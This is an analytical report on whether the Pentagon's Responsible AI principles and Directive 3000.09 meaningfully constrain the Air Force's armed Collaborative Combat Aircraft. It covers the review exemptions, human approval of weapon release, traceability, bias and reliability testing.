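# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Principles and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

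## What are the Pentagon's AI principles, and what is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; since 2025 also the Department of War) adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). They commit the department to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Air Force is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters and carry out parts of a mission under software control. These aircraft are armed. A General Atomics prototype has fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

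DoD finalized its AI principles four years before it ordered the first CCA prototypes, and it intended them to cover every use of AI in the department, including payroll software. The question is whether such general principles constrain a specific armed aircraft.

### The five principles

The wording began with the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises DoD's leaders but does not speak for them. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Board for ethical principles in 2018. It issued them on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of meetings and deliberation, according to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the study drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments, and the Board also tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants attack a proposal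 to find its weak points. Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, announced DoD's own version on 24 February 2020. DoD had adopted it on 21 February, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary.

The first principle in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, "responsible", requires DoD personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board reasoned that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so responsibility has to stay with humans. The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Board pointed to Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons,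 which already used the word, and to a 2016 statement in which the US defended it because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon.

"Equitable" commits DoD to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", meaning systematic errors that can come from unrepresentative training data. The Board avoided the more usual word "fair" because DoD does not aim for fair fights. It expected the principle to matter mostly outside combat, such as in promotion decisions, though it also wanted targeting software to be deliberately biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

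To make AI "traceable", DoD must ensure that the relevant people have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", including how its makers developed it and how it operates. Auditors must be able to examine the methods, data sources and design documents. The Board suggested data sheets recording where training data came from, logs of who used a system and for what, and reviews after each deployment. It also noted that a small system at the front may not have room to store the data needed for such a review.

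A "reliable" AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. DoD can therefore infer little about how a capability will perform one task from a good test result on another. When several AI systems work together, testers would have to examine the combination as well as each part. The Board wrote that doing this adequately "may in fact be impossible" because there are too many situations to test or simulate.

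The "governable" principle requires DoD to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have the "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways.

DoD kept the Board's five headings and changed something under each of them.

| Principle | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Text DoD adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" remain responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
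| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | a "domain of use"; tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | defined "uses"; tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement" for "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" for "unintended behavior" |

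Some of these edits strengthen the text. DoD changed the Board's "should" to "will" throughout. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that "relevant personnel" covers more people than the Board's wording did. The broader wording helps when the system is an aircraft because it includes squadron commanders, who are seldom technical experts.

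Other edits loosen it. One replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness", which can mean only that the software does its job, whereas robustness means that it holds up under conditions its designers did not expect, such as an enemy trying to jam or deceive a combat jet. Dropping "outcomes" probably matters less than it seems to, because the law of war still binds commanders and a state is still responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces.

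The edit to "governable" bears most directly on weapons. The Board's compromise wording asked for disengagement by a human or by automatic means, and DoD removed the mention of both. The adopted text still calls for an ability to switch the system off, but it doesn't specify who or what must have that ability. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, read it as giving the ability to human operators, which is a natural reading but goes beyond the text. The Board had already declined to demand that every AI system have a complete off switch. It explained in a footnote that DoD uses ordinary weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department.

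On any ordinary reading, the principles cover CCA software that chooses air-combat tactics. The 2021 memorandum from the U.S. Department of Defense applies them to DoD AI "of any scale", expressly including AI-enabled autonomous systems for warfighting. The Board stressed that AI and autonomy are different, since an autonomous machine can run on software with no AI in it, but it defined AI broadly enough to include older rule-based programs as well as machine learning.

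The people involved knew that having principles on paper would not be enough. The first of the Board's twelve recommendations was that DoD formalize the principles through official policy so that they would last. Shanahan, in remarks that Klare quotes, called devising them "the easy part" and said the hard part was "understanding where those ethics principles need to be applied". DoD first assigned coordination of that work to Shanahan's center and later to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), its central AI office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

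### The aircraft

The Air Force wants the CCA largely because modern crewed fighters are too expensive to buy in the numbers it thinks a war against a well-armed opponent would need. A cheaper uncrewed jet can add to the fleet, fly ahead of the crewed aircraft and take risks that commanders would not ask of a pilot. The Air Force wants CCAs eventually to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and electronic jamming with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The first batch, called Increment 1, has a narrower job. Mehta and Marrow (2026) reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that its mission is air superiority, or fighting for control of the air, and that its combat radius is 700 nautical miles.

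General Atomics, which has long made military drones, builds the FQ-42A, and Anduril, a much younger defence company, builds the FQ-44A. Both won prototype contracts in April 2024 against Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and both had aircraft in flight testing during 2025. (The prototypes were called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, and the Air Force drops the "Y" for production.) The Air Force invited all five original bidders to compete again for production contracts, and the same two won. It announced the contracts on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule.

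Those contracts cover engineering development and the first three production lots. The Air Force has not disclosed how many aircraft each company will build, and the price is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter programmes, told reporters that the Air Force is meeting a target of about one-third the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow put the price of a recent F-35A at around $82.5 million, so a CCA should cost less than $30 million. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested roughly $1.4 billion to develop the aircraft and nearly $1 billion to buy them.

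The planned fleet has grown quickly. In June the Air Force spoke of having more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A month later General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise output (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*).

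Testing has had one serious setback, the crash of a General Atomics prototype in California shortly after take-off in April 2026. The type resumed flying in May with a software fix, after about six weeks on the ground. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the contract decision. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that by October an F-22 pilot was giving high-level directions to an Anduril aircraft in flight.

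A second increment is at a much earlier stage. Nine companies hold initial development contracts for it, and the Air Force runs it as a separate competition. Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead* that as many as six designs could go forward and that the current concept refinement phase could end by May 2027. The design of those aircraft is therefore still open, while the Increment 1 airframes are more or less settled.

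### Software sold separately

A CCA needs software for two jobs. Flight autonomy holds the jet stable, follows a route, takes off and lands. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task, such as where to fly in a formation, how to approach an enemy aircraft or when to turn away. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, flew several CCAs in formation and ran tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The two kinds of software must work closely together. If the mission software commands a violent turn, the flight software must still keep the airframe within its limits.

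Flight autonomy depends on the particular airframe, so it normally comes from the company that builds the aircraft. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft, under a policy it calls "software sold separately". By July 2024 it had picked five firms for this work (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). The June 2026 awards set up a pool of six: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money to compete over two six-month rounds. The first round ends around the end of 2026, when the Air Force will drop one or two of the three. By summer 2027 it plans to have a single primary supplier whose software is ready for initial operations.

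The software's licence terms are unusual for a weapon. The U.S. Air Force will pay the full fee only if the software gives pilots a combat capability they find useful, and for six years it can order licences from any company in the pool, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. All the suppliers must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned interface standards, so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. The Marine Corps, Navy and U.S. Special Operations Command have agreed to share a baseline for autonomy with the Air Force, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

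Buying the jet and its software separately keeps the Air Force from depending on one manufacturer, lets it replace weak software without replacing the jet, and gives it control of the standard that joins the two. But it also divides knowledge of how a given aircraft behaves among several companies. Two airframes and six software suppliers make twelve possible pairings, and in most of them the company that built the jet did not write the code that determines its tactics. Another company may supply the software that links pilot and aircraft, since the Air Force is running a separate competition for command-and-control software.

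If an FQ-42A carrying Shield AI's software turned towards the wrong aircraft, General Atomics would know about the airframe and its flight controls, Shield AI would know why its program made that turn, and the supplier of the command software would know what order reached the jet. The Air Force, which owns the architecture and defined the task, would have to combine these accounts. The fault might lie in how the parts interacted, even if each worked as its maker intended. Even the April crash, which involved one prototype and was followed by a fix within weeks, would have been harder to sort out if investigators had first needed to establish whose code had failed.

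The Board anticipated this kind of difficulty. It described responsibility for an AI system as a set of layers, the first of which lies with the people who design, buy and test it. It urged vendors, contractors, programme managers and DoD leaders to agree on who is responsible for what before an accident happens. It also warned that the government shields some defence suppliers from liability for harm to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks in development. The adopted wording of "responsible" partly addresses the difficulty by placing the duty on DoD personnel, however many companies are involved. But they will be responsible for software whose supplier can change during the aircraft's service life.

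## Which rules apply the principles to the aircraft?

The principles assign duties, but they include no procedure for checking whether a particular weapon meets those duties. For armed aircraft, most of that procedure is in Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. DoD issued the directive in November 2012, more than seven years before it adopted the principles, and added the principles to the directive when it reissued it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

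The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) repeats all five principles in full. The directive requires DoD to follow them when designing, developing, deploying or using AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. DoD must also follow the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, its 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice. Both the commanders who use the weapons and the offices that develop them must comply. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a CCA that carried only sensors, though the principles would still cover the aircraft's AI.

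### Human judgment without manual control

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander might therefore exercise the necessary judgment before take-off, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The primer also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

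More specific requirements support the standard. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After initial operational testing, DoD must test further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. These requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

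### When top officials must approve a weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if DoD intends it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile in. The directive also classes a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets unless an operator stops it, and calls this type "operator-supervised".

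Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

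Before development, the three officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. If the weapon uses AI, there must be plans to keep it consistent with the AI Ethical Principles. Before fielding, the officials verify that the training and controls have been shown to support human judgment, and that testing has shown engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For the principles, however, they need only verify a prediction that deployment and use "will be consistent" with them. A programme office can document its case with the CDAO's optional Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments and checklists.

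In major programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision that normally opens engineering development. The CCA contracts of June 2026 cover engineering development, so the first approval was probably due by then if the aircraft needed senior review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so tests such as the missile shot over the Mojave do not count.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

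- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which DoD intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets in order to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which could include some forms of electronic jamming.

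The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter a good deal for the CCA. Unlike the exemption for defending crewed platforms, it is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. With a pilot supervising, a CCA might shoot down missiles aimed at itself or at another CCA, in a mode that never went through senior review. A missile is plainly materiel. It is less clear whether a fighter with a pilot inside also counts, and the directive only refers readers to DoD's dictionary for the term.

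The three senior officials do not have to approve a finding that a weapon is exempt. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires programmes to document the finding. A service that is unsure whether a weapon is exempt can ask the directive's working group for advice.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". This lifts the requirement for the two approvals and the list of things to verify. The human-judgment rule and the duty to follow the AI Ethical Principles still apply, but the waiver removes the review in which senior officials would check compliance with them. The directive is only department policy, and the January 2026 AI strategy created a board to waive rules that no statute requires.

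### One aircraft, three orders

The following hypothetical example shows how the definitions work. It does not describe any reported capability of the CCA. Suppose a pilot could give the same aircraft three different orders.

| Order to the CCA | Class under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one aircraft that the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a group that the pilot has specified | Semi-autonomous if the group is a particular flight of aircraft; autonomous if it is a type or class | No for a particular flight; yes for a type or class |
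| Attack any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |

In the single-target case, the pilot has selected the target, even though the CCA then plans its own approach and decides when to fire.

Whether an order to attack a group of aircraft is a semi-autonomous or an autonomous task depends on how the pilot describes the group. The directive's glossary gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, and it expressly excludes a general class or a particular model. "Attack those four aircraft approaching from the north" would therefore be a semi-autonomous task, while "Attack every enemy fighter of this model" would be an autonomous one because the CCA would have to decide which aircraft fitted the description.

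An order to attack anything hostile in an area leaves all target selection to the software. Drawing a tight boundary on the map may make the attack safer, but it doesn't select a target. If the CCA had to report each aircraft it found and wait for the pilot to choose it as a target, the task would become semi-autonomous again.

A CCA that the Air Force intended to use in all three ways would need senior review as a whole, because it loses the semi-autonomous exemption if even one mode is meant to be autonomous. The Air Force plans to replace the aircraft's software, and an update that added the area order to a semi-autonomous CCA would create an autonomous weapon that nobody had reviewed. For an autonomous CCA that officials had already approved, a new supplier's algorithms would need fresh approval if they "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive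 does not define how much difference is substantial.

The exemptions depend on how DoD intends to use a weapon, so software that can do more than its approved use may still escape review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out an entire attack by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. As a safeguard, the directive bars combatant commanders from using or modifying a weapon beyond its exemption without senior approval.

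### Who can authorize a CCA to fire?

The Air Force has promised closer human control of the CCA than the directive requires. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022), officials working on the aircraft said a human would have to approve a weapons launch. The Air Force's press release on the 2026 missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, is firmer. It states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

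In the same release, General Dale White, who manages DoD's most critical weapon programmes, said the tests showed that the CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot chooses the target and approves the shot and the software then carries out the remaining steps, which would be semi-autonomous operation. But "parameters" might also mean an area and a description of the enemy, and the pilot would then be giving something close to the area order. The earlier test steps favour the narrower reading, because the U.S. Air Force used them to check that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely in a simulated environment.

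The directive does not require a human to approve every CCA shot, since it defines weapons that work without an operator in the loop and provides a route to approve them. Human approval of each shot is therefore an Air Force commitment. The service could drop it without any change to the directive, although the aircraft would then probably need senior review. Officials sometimes describe this control as a requirement of the directive. On a panel covered in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, one speaker cited the directive as requiring humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. The article explains that, in practice, operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release of weapons. Another panellist said that test teams had made autonomous agents request permission in airborne experiments. A defence official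 went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

There is no known public record of a senior review or a waiver for the CCA. If all its modes are semi-autonomous, as the Air Force's statements suggest, it needs neither. The programme would have to document that conclusion, but the directive does not require DoD to publish it.

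DoD has also become more secretive about the reviews in general. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. After the 2023 rewrite, officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A senior DoD expert told the outlet in August 2023 that the department had "started that process", but would not elaborate because the details were classified. At least one review may have been under way by then, though the expert could have meant the new procedures in general. The 2019 statement does not show how many weapons have been reviewed since.

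### Should DoD tighten the definitions?

Two analyses from 2026 criticize the directive's definitions on different grounds. The one in Just Security concerns the limits of a "specific target group". In its example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander's selection has lapsed.

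The same thing could easily happen in the air, where a flight of four might split up within seconds of detecting a threat and mix with other aircraft. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon that can't carry out the operator's intentions to break off or request more input. But it doesn't specify how long a selection lasts, or what confidence level the software must reach to re-identify the selected aircraft. Requiring the CCA to track that aircraft continuously, or else check with the pilot again, would settle most such cases.

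In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that DoD still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that delivers the force. They want the definition to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them. This argument fits the CCA well because the Air Force buys the aircraft, the mission software and the command software separately. If command software assigned a target to a CCA without anyone choosing it, a reviewer who looked only at the aircraft might conclude that it was just carrying out an order.

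But the present text may already cover that case. It defines an operator as a person, so a target picked by software is not one that an operator selected, provided DoD treats the software and the aircraft as one weapon system. Software that proposes targets for a busy pilot to approve is a harder problem. The pilot's approval keeps the weapon semi-autonomous, even if the pilot takes only half a second to give it. The CSIS definition would not change this because it too applies only where no operator intervenes. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would instead extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change".

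There is also a serious case for leaving the wording flexible. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that the right level of human judgment may differ between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The 2016 statement that the Defense Innovation Board cited made the same point. The definitions also depend on what the human does rather than on how advanced the machine is, so they need not change with each new kind of algorithm. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology.

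This is a better argument for keeping "appropriate" vague than for keeping "specific target group" vague. The amount of judgment a pilot needs varies between weapons. But the meaning of "specific target group" determines whether top officials examine the weapon, and a programme office with a deadline has an incentive to interpret the term broadly.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not mention the AI Ethical Principles or senior review.

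The memorandum's term "controllable" largely overlaps with the principle "governable", and "robust" restores a quality that DoD removed from its principles in 2020. Nothing in the memorandum's list clearly corresponds to "traceable". The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. That would apply to the CCA's software suppliers.

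A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing, reviews and human judgment. Gallego warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict US access to its bases. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

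The 90 days ended on 3 September, and as of early December 2026 there was no public report of a reissued directive. DoD may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. Whether the directive is still linked to the AI Ethical Principles is therefore unconfirmed, and the classification of the three orders is based on the 2023 text. If DoD redefined "specific target group", the classification of the order to attack a group would be the first to change.

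Congress could make parts of the directive law, so that DoD could no longer rewrite them on its own. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 defence bill that would do this for the existing review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the bill, operators would need ways to intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. DoD would also have to log failures and near misses. NOTUS noted that the bill still doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment would look like. The House bill has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer the Arms Control Association considered final passage of the new rules uncertain.

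Three laws already require DoD to report to the congressional defence committees. It must report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The newest law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. None of the three laws expressly requires DoD to report a finding that a weapon is exempt, so the Air Force could class the CCA as semi-autonomous without having to notify Congress under any of them.

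## What would each principle require of the aircraft, and is that clear enough to test?

A tester could not pass or fail a CCA on any of the five principles as DoD wrote them, but each includes at least one duty that a tester could check if the Air Force added a number, a set of conditions or the name of a person. The public evidence comes mostly from flight-test announcements, which show that an aircraft did something at least once but seldom show how often it would succeed.

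### Responsible

A pilot who directs a CCA has to supervise it while also flying a fighter. The Air Force's solution is for the pilot to give brief orders and leave the details to software. An F-22 pilot first did this with a CCA in flight in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot acted as a "quarterback", sending high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A, and the aircraft's software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of CCA during the summer without controlling them. Anduril said at the time that it had already tested in-flight control in simulation, both with software alone and with real hardware connected.

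The Air Force had tested parts of this earlier. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Military Times (2026) reported in February that a YFQ-42A had followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

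These flights are good evidence that an order can reach the aircraft and that the software can act on it, but much weaker evidence that a pilot can exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in combat. The October flight involved one CCA and simulated tasks, so the pilot did not have to supervise several aircraft or decide whether to take a real shot. In November, Shield AI's software flew several CCAs together, but a pilot may still find it hard to supervise aircraft that can hold formation on their own.

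A pilot can also approve every shot and still exercise little judgment. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) point to friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defence system, whose operators trusted it so much that it became in effect fully autonomous. They warn that data from CCAs could overload the people monitoring the aircraft, and that a 14-inch tablet can display only a limited amount of it. They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the targeting system works, know enough about the situation and be able to scrutinize the machine's choices. Their article concerns CCAs for electronic warfare rather than the Increment 1 fighters, but an F-22 pilot would face the same difficulty.

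An evaluator could test this in a simulator by having the software propose some wrong targets and counting how many the pilot rejects. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, has recommended simulations and exercises as a way for operators to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The planted errors would show when pilots trusted the software too much. But the principle does not specify how many errors a pilot must catch, or how many CCAs one pilot may supervise. That second number may well rise. Colonel John Cummings of Air Combat Command told Defense Daily that the CCA and another drone programme both aim to use autonomy to "reduce the number of humans on the loop".

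Accountability is easier to check. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a Navy-funded study of military autonomy in general, argues that a human must be legally accountable for an autonomous system at all times. A tester could check whether a named person is in charge of a CCA at every moment of a mission, including when a ground operator hands it over to a pilot and when an enemy shoots down that pilot's fighter.

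### Equitable

On a CCA, this principle would most likely apply to target recognition. The Defense Innovation Board's glossary lists several causes of biased outputs, including unrepresentative training data, mistaken assumptions and using a system for something it was not built to do. If developers trained a recognition program mostly on common fighters in clear weather, it might make more mistakes with a rare transport aircraft, with a familiar fighter seen from an unusual angle, or in heavy cloud. Those mistakes would put allied crews and airline passengers at risk.

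Stumborg and colleagues sort the risks of autonomous systems into 13 categories. The category that includes bias explicitly excludes lethal autonomous weapons. The danger to an airliner would fall under a different category, which covers a system's ability to identify people and objects that the law protects. An evaluator who looked for CCA problems only under bias could therefore miss the most serious one.

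Enemy deception makes testing harder. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a Chinese military strategy to "hide the real and inject the false", and ask how developers can train a machine to treat its own sensor data as possibly false. They note that an enemy could learn and defeat a standard test for deception. A program that performed equally well on every type of aircraft in data without deception might still fail badly against false signals designed to imitate one of those types.

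To test for bias, an evaluator would measure the error rate separately for each type of aircraft and each condition, since a good average can hide a bad result for a rare type. The principle does not list the types or set the largest acceptable difference between their error rates. It requires only "deliberate steps to minimize" bias, so a contractor could arguably comply by documenting the steps it took, whatever the result. The July 2026 missile test provides little evidence about bias because the U.S. Air Force fired at a digital target, so the aircraft did not have to tell a real enemy from a real airliner.

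### Traceable

Investigators would need logs to reconstruct why a CCA turned towards the wrong aircraft. Stumborg and colleagues distinguish between logs kept before delivery, which record where the data, software and hardware came from, and logs kept in operation, which record the system's inputs, actions and outcomes. A tester can check both kinds. After a practice mission, the tester could feed the recorded inputs back into the same version of the software and see whether it made the same decision.

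A replay reproduces a decision but doesn't explain it. Hayhurst and colleagues describe current machine-learning programs as a "black box" that cannot explain certain behaviours, and ask how a commander can reasonably be responsible for using one. A partial solution is to change one input at a time. If the tester removes a radar signal and the aircraft still turns, that signal was probably not the reason for the turn. The Board similarly proposed probing systems with hypothetical cases, and it wanted more assurance where lives are at stake. But neither the Board nor the adopted principle defines how good an explanation must be before the "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding".

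The Air Force's policy of mixing vendors affects how much an investigator could learn. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported that the Air Force had already put Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft. In February, Shield AI expected to start flight tests on Anduril's aircraft within months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

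The government owns the interface between aircraft and software, so it could require a log of every message that crosses it. But the reasons for a decision lie inside the vendor's program. To examine them, the Air Force would need contractual rights to the code and training data, or at least to a copy of the program it could run in tests. It would also have to keep old versions after changing suppliers, because investigators couldn't use a new program to reconstruct an accident that happened under an earlier one. A tester could check for each of these rights by reading the contract, but the principle does not list them.

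### Reliable

Testing for reliability begins with defining the exact task. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and combat beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. A good record in dogfights is weak evidence that the software will be reliable in the longer-range tactics that CCAs flew in November, where it may have to judge what it is facing from faint and incomplete signals.

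Defining a task well is not enough to produce a test. The table compares the principle with an invented specification that does not come from the CCA programme.

| What a tester needs | "Reliable" as DoD adopted it | Invented specification |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An "explicit, well-defined" use | Identify aircraft beyond visual range before asking the pilot for permission to fire |
| Error to count | Not given | Labelling a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile |
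| Acceptable rate | Not given | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Conditions | Not given | Eight named aircraft types, by day and night, with and without jamming |
| Confidence | Not given | 95% |

Under the principle alone, one evaluator could accept an error rate of 1 in 10 and another could reject 1 in 10,000. The invented specification would set the limit and determine how much testing the Air Force would have to do. To reach 95% confidence, testers need a run of successes long enough that a system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it. For *n* encounters without a mistake, that chance is 0.999ⁿ, so *n* must be at least 2,995. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 encounters. If the Air Force also wanted to satisfy "equitable" by proving the rate separately for each of the eight types, it would need almost 24,000 encounters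 without a mistake.

No test programme could fly that many, so most would have to take place in simulation. Flights would then serve mainly to check whether the simulation was accurate. The Air Force seems to see its tests this way. General Dale White said the missile shot let the service "validate our digital integration models with actual data". A complete specification would also state how closely simulated and flight results must agree. The simulated encounters would have to differ in realistic ways, because repeating one easy scenario 2,995 times would prove very little.

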